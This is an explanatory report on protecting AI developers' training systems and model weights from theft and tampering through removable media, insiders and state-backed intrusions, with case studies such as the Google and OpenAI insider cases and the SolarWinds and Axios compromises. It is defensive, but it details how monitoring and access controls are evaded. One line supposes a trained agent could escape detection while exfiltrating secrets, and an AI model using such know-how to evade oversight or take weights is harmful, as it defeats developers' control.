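No one is publicly known to have used removable media to steal from or tamper with a leading AI developer's training system, and none of the removable-media cases in RAND's 2024 study involved such a system. But attackers have little reason to rely on a drive if they can get in over a network, as in the LiteLLM attacks, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how an isolated training system would fare.

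A drive gets around the limits that developers place on outgoing network traffic. The 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model fit on a pocket-sized external drive. At 400 megabytes per second, copying them would take:

2,000,000 MB ÷ 400 MB per second = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes

Stealing all the weights would take 20 years over a network with RAND's suggested cap of 5 per cent of the weights a year. A version compressed to a quarter of the size would take 21 minutes to copy to a drive. The thief would need a working port on a machine that can read the complete weights, so the servers that store checkpoints need more protection from people with drives than a single accelerator does.

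Datasets travel in the other direction. The K2 team's 21.6 terabytes of published training data would need eleven 2-terabyte drives and take about 15 hours to copy at the same speed. The draft SL5 standard also relies on physical media for large transfers between enclaves, so their use could become more common as developers isolate their systems further.

Encryption prevents a courier who copies a shipped drive from reading its files, and checksums reveal whether the files changed in transit. Neither protects against files that were poisoned before shipment, and a checksum of the files does not cover the drive's firmware, which can carry malicious code.

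A large cluster has many disks, some of which hold pieces of checkpoints or training data, and disks leave the data center when they fail. RAND describes discarded storage as an easy and low-risk opportunity for attackers, and notes several companies that failed to destroy the data on drives they threw away. A broken disk is particularly hard to dispose of safely because it may no longer respond to an erase command, while a specialist might still be able to read it. The supplier may also want it back under warranty. If the developer has encrypted the disk from the start, destroying every copy of the key makes the contents unreadable.

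Drives still in use can also be lost. In 2017 an employee of Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB drive in the street. It held details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

A repair technician's laptop can carry malware just as a USB drive can, because it may have been connected to the internet or another customer's network the day before. Data-centre contractors can be a risk even if they don't work on the computers. At the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui, attackers posing as night cleaners installed devices that recorded keystrokes to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND warns that attackers can exploit any service with access to a room containing sensitive equipment.

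An attacker can also start by compromising a less secure partner. Trend Micro observed the espionage group Tropic Trooper move from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network, using malware that spreads on USB drives. An AI developer's less secure partner might be a data supplier or a company that maintains the cooling system.

### Closing ports and approving devices

The simplest defence is to stop computers from accepting drives. NIST recommends that organisations disable unneeded ports, in software or with locks, epoxy glue or locked cabinets. An administrator, or an attacker who has gained administrator rights, can reverse a software setting. Glue is harder to undo, but the machine may need that port for its next repair. Organisations therefore tend to grant exceptions. The US Air Force's command for the Middle East, AFCENT, told staff not to plug in anything without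 explicit approval, but it also explained how to request a waiver for an external hard drive.

Disabling Autorun, the Windows feature that starts programs from a newly connected drive, blocks one old method of attack, but a USB device may not behave like a drive. Tischer and colleagues cite research from 2014 in which an attacker rewrote a USB drive's firmware so that the computer treated it as a keyboard and accepted the commands it sent as keystrokes. A rule that blocks only storage devices would not stop this attack.

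In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, RAND's Sella Nevo described a $180 USB charging cable with a concealed computer that lets an attacker control a machine wirelessly. Nevo was confident that someone would use such a cable if an attacker left it on a shelf at a technology company, but had seen no reports of its use in a real attack.

An approved-device list allows only drives that the organisation has bought, labelled and registered. NIST advises labels that state who may use each drive, on which system and for what purpose. The list blocks a drive found in the car park, unless its firmware imitates an approved one. An approved drive can still carry malware from an infected office computer, which is how most of the frameworks in ESET's review worked. Developers can reduce this risk by reserving each drive for particular machines and reformatting it before using it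 elsewhere, as NIST recommends, but reformatting does not remove malicious firmware.

### Screening what comes in

At a scanning station, a separate computer checks every drive before anyone connects it to the isolated network. The Japanese army's experience shows the limits of relying on scans, which work best against known malware. State-backed attackers can write new code for a single target, and the station's list of known threats goes out of date unless someone updates it regularly. The station also handles drives from many sources, so if it becomes infected, it can spread malware to all of them.

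Malware scans also miss poisoned text, so a training system needs a separate check of the data itself.

One-way import is a stronger protection against theft. Staff can copy incoming files to a write-once disc, load it into the isolated system and then destroy the disc, or send the data through a hardware link that works only inward. All the malware in ESET's review depended on a drive that carried stolen files back out, so a rule that no incoming device may leave would have blocked that route. The rule does not prevent sabotage. Staff also have to export results and logs, so the people who approve outgoing media need to be able to recognise hidden data.

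### Records, disposal and searches

NIST tells organisations to log each use of portable media, including the user, the computer, the device's serial number and the time. It also recommends automatic alerts when someone inserts a drive or transfers data. *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods, also recommends software that detects and blocks attempts to copy sensitive data to a USB device. These controls can catch a theft early, since a copy that takes 83 minutes gives staff time to react to an alert. But an intruder may have disabled the software they depend on, and a log without alerts or blocking usually helps only after the drive is gone.

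NIST wants staff to review, approve, track and document the erasure of every device before disposal, and refers organisations to its guidelines on media sanitisation. These steps can miss a disk that nobody listed. A technician may replace a failed disk and leave the old one on a shelf, and a contractor's certificate of destruction is little use if the contractor never received the disk. Regularly checking the disks in each server against the inventory would expose such gaps.

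Some devices never pass through an official entry point. At SL3, RAND expects developers to sweep the premises routinely and meticulously for unauthorised devices. SL4 bans devices near the systems that hold the weights, and SL5 adds rigorous inspections and supervised access for everyone. A sweep may catch a keystroke recorder that stays for months but miss a drive that someone removes after an hour. It may also miss a cable with a hidden chip, which can look the same as an ordinary cable.

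Metal detectors and bag checks at exits can find an external disk, but a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, enough for the compressed weights of a trillion-parameter model. Finding such a card reliably would require intrusive searches of every employee and contractor each time they leave. A developer can rely less on searches by keeping the weights on machines with no usable ports, in rooms that nobody enters alone.

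## How insiders misuse access and how it is restricted

Rules about drives, rooms and network connections depend on employees to follow them. Some employees also have permission to open the files that the rules protect, so a theft can look like ordinary work. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it.

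### Why insiders do harm

Some insiders are careless and mean no harm, such as the LiteLLM employee who published a file containing a master key and the Microsoft researchers who shared an entire storage account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include employees who give away research secrets in casual conversation or at conferences, which technical controls alone cannot prevent. A disgruntled insider intends harm but may act alone, leaving no suspicious payment or foreign contact for the employer to find.

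Other insiders act on behalf of an outsider. RAND calls this human intelligence and divides it into five attack vectors: bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, organisational leverage and organisationally approved access.

A case at Twitter illustrates bribery. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. A jury later found one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty on six counts. The department said he had taken bribes for users' private information, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East, which shows that employees outside engineering can also be useful insiders.

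In extortion, the attacker threatens an employee, perhaps with exposure of a secret or harm to relatives abroad. This can suddenly make someone with a clean record dangerous, and that person has strong reasons to hide the threat. A confidential way to report threats can help if employees trust that they won't lose their jobs for using it.

Candidate placement means getting the attacker's own agent hired. North Korean IT workers, for example, have used false or stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Many seem mainly to want the salary, which helps fund their government, but they have the same access as someone who took the job to steal. Companies that never meet their staff in person are especially exposed.

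Outsiders can gain access through the company instead of through one employee. A government might use organisational leverage, demanding to see a company's technology before letting it sell in the country. A business partner might have organisationally approved access, such as a copy of a model received under contract. Mistral's leaked model came from a customer with approved access. Controls on a developer's own staff do little to protect a copy it has given to others.

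### The theft at Google

The trial of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, produced an unusually detailed record of an insider theft. The Wire China reported that Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The uploads began in May 2022, the same month he spoke to the chairman of a Beijing start-up that soon offered him a job as chief technology officer.

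By December 2023 Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. Those pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files of know-how about the training system were probably far too small to trigger a limit designed for terabytes of weights.

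Google's monitoring software relied partly on details such as a document's author and original folder to recognise confidential material, and copying and pasting removed those details. The company's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, so even an alarm that wrongly flagged only one event in 10,000 would give investigators 600 false alarms a day.

Google noticed 66 uploaded files in early December 2023. Some contained information about employees, which made the security team suspect that Ding was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices, and the investigator closed the case. Ding resigned on 26 December. The Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen files to a personal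 computer less than two weeks before that, which would have been after he signed the statement.

Ding was in China during the interview. He had given his employee badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while Ding's laptop connected from Beijing's time zone. Google could have compared the two locations but did not. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after the company began requiring office attendance, so a comparison might have flagged many innocent cases.

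Someone outside Google exposed the theft in late December by telling the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. By then Ding had been taking documents for about 19 months.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or known that it would. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).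 Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The defence described the files as personal notes, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone. A defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could use them to replicate Google's system. The damage may therefore have been small. But although the ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, it went undetected for 19 months at a company with Google's resources. A trained agent would probably have had a good chance of going undetected too.

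### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors have also charged a former OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record confidential conversations. They have not proved the charge, and Alfozan did not enter a plea at his first court appearance in October 2026.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives discussed research and product plans, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to work out where the device came from and who had planted it. An FBI affidavit alleges that a hidden camera then filmed the accused employee, Alfozan, checking the device.

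Security staff found a second recorder in a bag that Alfozan had left in a printer room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Both devices encrypted their recordings, although the first was built around a circuit board that sells for $13.99. OpenAI gradually reduced Alfozan's access during the investigation and later fired him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The charge carries up to five years in prison.

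Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

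The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The bail ruling did not decide whether Alfozan planted the recorder.

OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Researchers argued that the case showed a need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, DiMolfetta and Croxton reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026). But restricting access to files does not prevent someone from bugging a room. Prosecutors say Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, so a better lock might have helped,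 as might the regular sweeps for unauthorised devices that RAND recommends.

### Tampering from inside

Insiders can also sabotage training. A researcher with permission to edit a data filter could let harmful documents through, and an engineer who can write to the checkpoint store could damage the saved weights.

Some sabotage could be mistaken for accidental failure. Large training runs often stop by accident, so a saboteur who crashed a few more jobs might waste weeks of work before anyone suspected it was deliberate.

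The best precautions restrict and record changes, through code review and a separate account for each person. At SL3, RAND also recommends frequently comparing a system's settings with a trusted baseline copy. This can reveal an unauthorised change, but not a harmful one that a colleague approved and the team then added to the baseline.

### Fewer people and narrower access

To protect the weights, a developer first has to list everyone who can read them. The list should include administrators who can grant themselves access, staff who manage the encryption keys, and anyone who can change a program that opens the weights. It is often longer than the official list of users. The developer can then remove access for everyone who does not need to read the weights.

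Most people who lose direct access to a model's weights can still use the model through a restricted interface. A researcher sends a question to a program on a protected server. The program checks the researcher's identity, runs the model and returns the answer. It can also accept training data and settings for fine-tuning, run the job and store the new weights on the server. The researcher can test the fine-tuned model but never receives the weights file.

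Even if an interface offers only simple functions and caps the number of questions each account can ask, the engineers who maintain it could add a function that copies the weights.

RAND recommends that more than one person approve rare and dangerous actions, such as exporting weights or changing the interface. With two-person approval, an engineer submits a request that states exactly what will happen and why. A second authorised employee reviews it on a separate device and approves it with a separate security key. The system then carries out only that request and records both names. If the engineer changes the destination or the file afterwards, the request needs new approval.

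Two-person approval fails if one attacker can act as both people. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the release system required approval from two engineers, but the attacker had stolen both of their tokens. Physical security keys would have made that harder. Approval also fails if the second person trusts the first and agrees to the request without reading it, which becomes more likely as requests pile up.

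### How the number of people affects the risk

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of becoming a malicious or coerced insider. This figure is an assumption for illustration, because nobody has published a reliable rate for AI developers. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of people, then:

chance of at least one insider = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of at least two = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

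| People with access | At least one insider in a year | At least two insiders in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

If each person can copy the weights alone, one insider is enough to steal them. Two-person approval raises the number needed to two, which helps a small group far more than a large one. It cuts the yearly risk by a factor of about 100 for a group of 20 people, but by less than a factor of three for a group of 1,000. Requiring three people would reduce the yearly risk for the larger group to about 8 per cent.

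The calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. But an insider might recruit a friend, and a foreign intelligence service that knows about the two-person rule might target two people. Either would make the chance of two insiders higher than the table shows.

But two insiders do not necessarily work together. One might want to sell the weights while the other steals documents for a different country, without either knowing about the other. Even if they cooperate, a developer can make it hard for them to approve each other's requests by choosing reviewers at random. In a pool of 1,000 people, a request from one insider would have a 1 in 999 chance of reaching the other. After 100 requests, the chance that at least one had reached the other insider would still be only about 10 per cent, and honest reviewers would have seen nearly all of them.

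The results also depend heavily on the assumed rate of 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a group of 20 would have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one insider and a 1.7 per cent chance of containing at least two. The chance of at least two would be about 90 times the figure in the table.

### Noticing misuse

Anomaly detection software looks for behaviour that differs from what a person or team normally does. If a researcher usually opens a few checkpoints a week from the office, the software might raise an alert when the same account opens 50 at night. Investigators then check for a good explanation, such as an urgent deadline.

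Anomaly detection works much better after a developer has narrowed access. If it wrongly flags one request in 10,000, an interface that handles 1,000 requests a day would produce one false alarm every ten days, so staff could investigate every alarm. A patient thief can still stay within the normal pattern of use, and if someone has been stealing since they joined the company, their thefts may be part of that pattern.

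RAND also recommends honeypots at SL3. These are decoys, such as a file that appears to contain weights but that nobody needs for their job. Few employees have an innocent reason to open one, so an alert deserves quick attention.

SL3 also includes an insider-threat programme, in which security, personnel and legal staff share warning signs that might seem harmless on their own. Google's investigator knew about Ding's uploads but did not know that his badge and laptop were on different continents. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that the case was "a big failure on the part of Google security". A team that had compared the badge and laptop records before the video interview would have had good reason to keep the case open.

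RAND advises developers to tell staff that the company monitors their use of the weights, to train them in security and to give them a way to report risks. It also recommends hiring outside testers to act as malicious employees. If a tester with an ordinary researcher's account can copy a checkpoint, the developer can fix the problem before a real insider uses it.

### Hiring and leaving

Pre-employment vetting can expose a false identity, an invented degree or a hidden job. A developer can also insist on meeting remote workers and checking their identity documents before sending them a laptop. These checks would make it much harder for an impostor to get in, but a state can prepare a convincing candidate who uses a real name and has real qualifications.

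Vetting also does little to predict what someone will do years later. Ding joined Google in 2019, began talking to a Chinese recruiter in August 2020 and started uploading documents in May 2022. Even a perfect check on his first day might have found nothing. Repeated checks on outside jobs could have helped, since he accepted a post at one company and founded another while working at Google. But such checks often depend on honest answers, and Ding lied when the investigator questioned him.

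Ding's last days at Google show why it matters how soon a departing employee loses access. Two days after resigning, he tried to open a series of internal documents and succeeded with some. Google suspended his network access within about an hour of the outside tip. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his work laptop, which Google locked half an hour later. The company collected the laptop on 4 January, three days before his booked flight to Beijing.

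A stricter procedure would cut an employee's access to sensitive systems as soon as they resign, collect their devices the same day and preserve the records before anyone can delete them. It would also cancel every token and key, including those in automated programs, and review the employee's file transfers from the previous months. The review matters most for an employee who finished stealing long before resigning.

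No exit procedure can remove what someone remembers. When the start-up's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once a person had left. Employment law does let people take general skills to a new job, and the line between a skill and a trade secret is often unclear in AI research. Dividing information into compartments can at least limit how many secrets each person learns.

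### How small the group should be

RAND considers it critical for SL3 to reduce the number of people with access. The table supports cutting that number to the low tens, since 20 people are far less likely than 1,000 to include an insider. But a small group is easier for an attacker to identify and study. A foreign intelligence service could concentrate its money and effort on those 20 people, which would raise the risk from each of them.

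The group of 20 would be as likely to include an insider as 1,000 ordinary employees only if each member's yearly chance of becoming one were about 4.9 per cent, 49 times the assumed rate. If the developer can also offer those 20 people better protection and support, a small group is clearly safer.

How much access restrictions hinder research depends on who loses access and what they get instead. A researcher who only asks the model questions may hardly notice, but one who studies its internal calculations may have to wait for an engineer to add a function to the interface. Approvals also take staff time, nearly 17 hours a day if a team makes 200 daily requests and each takes five minutes to review. A developer should therefore reserve two-person approval for actions that could expose or change the model, and let routine questions through without review.

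A group of 20 may also be too small to run a large cluster around the clock, especially if several people leave at once. In that case, the developer could let more engineers repair the machines while allowing only a few to decrypt the weights.

The same approach is less useful for algorithmic insights, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions to hurt productivity more. Restricting conversations between researchers interferes with their work more directly than putting a file behind an interface does.

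### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Foreign governments can offer their citizens money, appeal to their loyalty or threaten their families. Some security specialists therefore see close ties to a rival state as a reason for extra checks. But many AI researchers at American companies were born abroad, and a policy that treats them all as suspects could drive away people the companies need.

Under the China Initiative, which began during Donald Trump's first term, US prosecutors brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups objected, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. At Ding's trial, a prosecutor took care to tell the jury, "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed."

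Nationality is also a weak test of who will misuse their access. Suppose foreign-born employees were three times as likely as others to do so, with a yearly chance of 0.3 per cent instead of 0.1. In any year, 997 out of 1,000 of them would still pose no threat. A company that concentrated on them might overlook someone like Abouammo, a US citizen who took bribes from Saudi officials.

Restricted interfaces and two-person approval avoid much of this problem because they apply to everyone with the same access. A developer that needs to vet people can ask all of them about outside jobs, debts and contacts with foreign officials. These questions would still burden people with family abroad more than others, so a fair process would let them explain a contact before it affected their job.

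### Monitoring and whistleblowers

An employee who copies documents to show a regulator that a model is dangerous may leave the same traces in the logs as a thief. The security team that investigates may also report to the managers whose conduct the documents describe. Employees who expect the company to find and punish them may stay silent.

Heavy monitoring can also hurt security. An employee who has accidentally published a password may hide the mistake for fear of being fired, which gives attackers more time to use it. Someone facing blackmail may also avoid asking for help.

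The insight levels of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection, but that protection is effective only if it covers monitoring. A developer could provide a reporting channel that its security team cannot read and require two people from different departments to approve any search of an individual's records. It could also log each search so an outside reviewer can check whether managers were trying to identify a whistleblower.

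A thief might claim to be a whistleblower, but a developer can usually protect the weights without blocking honest reporting. A regulator may need test results, internal messages or a description of what the model did, but would rarely need an employee to take the weights. The developer can therefore forbid anyone acting alone to copy the weights and still let employees show safety documents to the authorities.

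## State-backed attackers and long-running intrusions

A foreign intelligence service can try to recruit one of a developer's employees, break in from outside, or do both. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the US National Security Agency as saying that foreign intelligence threats "are actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people. The agency was responding to reports that it had slowed the companies' work, and the quoted statement gives no cases, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

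### What "advanced" and "persistent" add

Most criminals look for any victim who might pay, and they move on if a company is hard to enter. They also tend to act quickly once inside. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours.

The attackers behind an advanced persistent threat (APT) have a particular target. If an employee ignores a fake email, the attackers can send a better one next month or try a supplier instead. After getting in, they may spend months avoiding anything that would raise an alarm.

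"Advanced" describes what these attackers can do when they need to. A group that has zero-days may still begin with a fake email, because sending one takes little effort and reveals little if someone reports it. Some of the group's advantages come from the power of the state behind it. RAND's Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require researchers and organisations with any presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. The rules also punish people for sharing the flaws with almost anyone else. Nevo added that capable attackers can break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to software makers, which would give the attackers a steady supply of new flaws.

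### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers begin by researching who works on the training system, what software the company uses and which suppliers have access. Much of this is public, in job advertisements, conference talks and employees' online profiles, and a developer cannot see who reads it. The security team may notice scans of its internet-facing machines or new web addresses that imitate the company's own, and employees may report odd approaches. In October 2026, the security company Proofpoint said that suspected Chinese hackers seeking the passwords of people working on AI policy had impersonated two insiders, one from Anthropic and one who used to work at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). Access to a policy expert's mailbox could help an attacker write a convincing message to someone who can reach the model weights.

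Next the attackers need a foothold, meaning control of one machine or account. They may get it through a fake login page, a server with an unfixed flaw or a malicious software update. Email filters, hardware keys and software that watches laptops for unusual programs can block or detect the attack at this stage, but employees also use their devices outside the office. RAND cites the Triangulation attack, which infected the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky. Anthropic's 2026 account describes a Russian espionage group that broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then used the networks to collect information about guests and offer them malware. An employer cannot monitor a hotel's network, so it has to rely on the protection built into the device.

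The first machine that attackers break into rarely gives access to the weights, so they look for passwords and tokens on it, try them on other systems and work towards accounts with more power. Security specialists call this lateral movement. It gives defenders one of their best chances to detect an intrusion, because intruders who don't know a network have to explore it. A laptop may contact servers that its owner has never used, or someone may try a decoy password left by the security team. An intruder who uses a stolen token at normal hours, on a system its owner opens every day, is much harder to spot.

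During the long quiet stage, attackers create several ways back in so that losing one doesn't end the operation. The Russian group registered its own devices with victims' organisations, and some of its malware stopped infected computers from receiving security updates. Defenders can look for devices and accounts that nobody requested, machines that have stopped updating, and regular small connections to an unfamiliar address. RAND wants developers to search for signs of compromise frequently at SL3 and continuously, on every device with access, at SL4. A team that finds one way in has to decide whether to close it immediately. Closing it may warn the attackers, who can switch to another, but waiting gives them more time to steal.

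The last stage of an intrusion is theft or tampering. Limits on outgoing data can expose the theft of model weights, unless the thief takes them slowly. Tampering is more likely to show up in code reviews, signed dataset records or comparisons with a trusted baseline.

### Aurora, SolarWinds and Storm-0558

In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, also hit other leading US companies, and RAND says it relied on targeted phishing. Wired, which RAND cites, reported that the attackers could alter Google's source code. That doesn't prove they changed anything, but it shows that an intruder who can steal code may also be able to tamper with it. A developer that finds an intruder copying its training code also has to check whether the intruder could write to the repository and,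 if so, whether every recent change came from a real employee. Google later redesigned its internal systems in an early large-scale use of zero trust.

Starting in 2019, a group called Cozy Bear, which experts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in software updates from SolarWinds, which supplies companies and governments with tools to manage their networks. About 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor, according to Nevo's account in Rodriguez and Harris. The attackers then chose just over 200 of them for further malware. These included Microsoft, several US government departments and the security company FireEye.

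The malware waited about two weeks before contacting the attackers' servers for instructions. The attackers controlled each of the 200 intrusions by hand and had undetected access for an estimated 14 months. FireEye exposed the campaign in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools.

Installing updates promptly helped this attack spread, and the updates' signatures gave no protection because the updates really did come from SolarWinds. But the malware needed to contact its operators, and a firewall that let the SolarWinds server reach only a few approved addresses would probably have blocked that contact. The same rule would suit an accelerator cluster, which has few good reasons to contact a new address in the middle of a training run.

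In 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. When a user logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token signed with a secret key. Other systems check the signature instead of asking for the password again. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could make valid-looking tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords or second proofs of identity. Microsoft had created the key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking software made it work for organisations' email as well.

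The State Department discovered the intrusion through unusual entries in its detailed mailbox logs, which cost extra at the time. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. RAND's list of attack vectors includes such cases as "access to secret material undermining a protocol". A developer's login system also depends on signing keys, and anyone who holds one may be able to impersonate any engineer who can open a checkpoint.

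All three campaigns are known because somebody eventually noticed them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. The known cases may therefore overstate how often defenders succeed, although nobody outside government can check the experts' claim.

### Why training rewards patience

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the weights usually improve along the way. An intruder who arrives early can copy an unfinished checkpoint, but has a good reason to wait for the finished model. After that, the developer starts on the next one. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, an intruder who stays as long as the SolarWinds attackers did can take a model trained with about 6.5 times as much computation as the one available on arrival:

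5^(14/12) ≈ 6.5

An intruder who wants to tamper with training can also take the time to study how the team filters data and reviews code, then make a change that resembles ordinary work. Developers reuse datasets and programs, so one successful change may affect several generations of models.

Each extra month gives the defenders another chance to find the intruder. If they have a 5 per cent chance of doing so in any month, the intruder has about a 49 per cent chance of lasting 14 months. If the defenders raise their monthly chance to 20 per cent, the intruder's chance falls to about 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative and assume that the monthly chance stays the same, but a quiet intruder may be hardest to find after the first few weeks. Even so, a security team can make a long stay very risky without catching most intruders in their first month.

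The damage from a long intrusion is also hard to repair. A developer that deletes its logs after 90 days cannot use them to reconstruct the start of an intrusion that lasted 14 months, so it may not know which datasets, checkpoints and backups predate the break-in. Anthropic's 2026 account describes a politically motivated hacker who altered a victim's website backups, so that restoring one would have brought the infection back. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping logs for several years and storing some backups where the training system's administrators cannot change them.

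### Why cost estimates mislead

Security teams sometimes judge a defence by how much it would cost to break. This can mislead them about states, which may already have a suitable flaw and the tools to use it. RAND gives the example of an estimate that an attacker would have to spend $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over a computer through a flaw in the Chrome browser. The estimate is reasonable for an attacker who starts with nothing, but a developer who applied it to a state might wrongly assume that a minor employee's laptop wasn't worth the expense.

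Suppose an agency spends $2 million on a zero-day and the software around it, and each operation then takes $20,000 of staff time. The first operation costs $2.02 million, and the next costs $20,000, about a hundredth as much. An agency that has already paid for its tools can therefore afford to attack targets that would be a poor investment for a newcomer.

Zero-days can last long enough for attackers to reuse them many times. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, found that those it examined lasted nearly seven years on average. RAND's study of model weights cites this work for its claim that most APTs persist for years before discovery, but the 2017 study's figure measures the lifetime of flaws rather than the length of intrusions. The SolarWinds attackers' 14 months is more direct evidence, though it comes from a single campaign.

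New flaws also keep appearing in widely used software. OpenSSL, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years, and RAND expects capable attackers to have access to several unreported flaws at any time. Machine-learning software may be easier to attack. Nevo called it "shockingly insecure" in 2024, citing GPU firmware that nobody had audited and training tools that depend on huge amounts of outside code.

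An agency that reuses a tool risks losing its investment, because a victim may notice the attack and report the flaw, and the maker can then fix it for everyone. In the example above, a 1 per cent chance of losing the $2 million tool adds $20,000 to the expected cost of an operation. A 10 per cent chance adds $200,000, which makes the operation 11 times as expensive as the staff time alone. A developer that detects attacks well and regularly shares what it finds can therefore deter some operations even if it cannot block the zero-day. An agency may still accept the risk for a target as valuable as the weights of a leading model.

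### State-linked attacks on AI companies

One of the best-documented state-linked incidents at an AI company affected OpenAI through Axios, a free library that programs use to communicate over the web. In late March 2026, attackers took over a lead maintainer's account and published two malicious versions of the library. The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026) reported that Google had attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, and that the malicious versions installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux computers.

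OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March an automated process that helps to sign the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions of Axios. The process had access to the certificate that customers' computers use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used the certificate to make malware look like ChatGPT.

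OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway and asked Mac users to update their applications. It found no evidence that the attackers had altered its software or compromised user data, its systems or its intellectual property. The incident happened because the process was misconfigured, with neither a pinned version nor a cooldown for new packages.

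The incident is evidence that a state-linked group's code ran inside an AI company's build system, but not that the group was after AI secrets. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and OpenAI was one of many organisations affected, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. Çıtak (2026) describes UNC1069 as financially motivated. But a broad attack through a supplier can become a targeted one, as when the SolarWinds attackers began with thousands of organisations and chose their targets later.

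After the Axios incident, OpenAI sped up its work on protecting the credentials in its build systems and on adding a cooldown. Fixing this known weakness everywhere took more than six weeks, and the work was unfinished when the malicious TanStack packages reached two employees' devices in May. OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates again.

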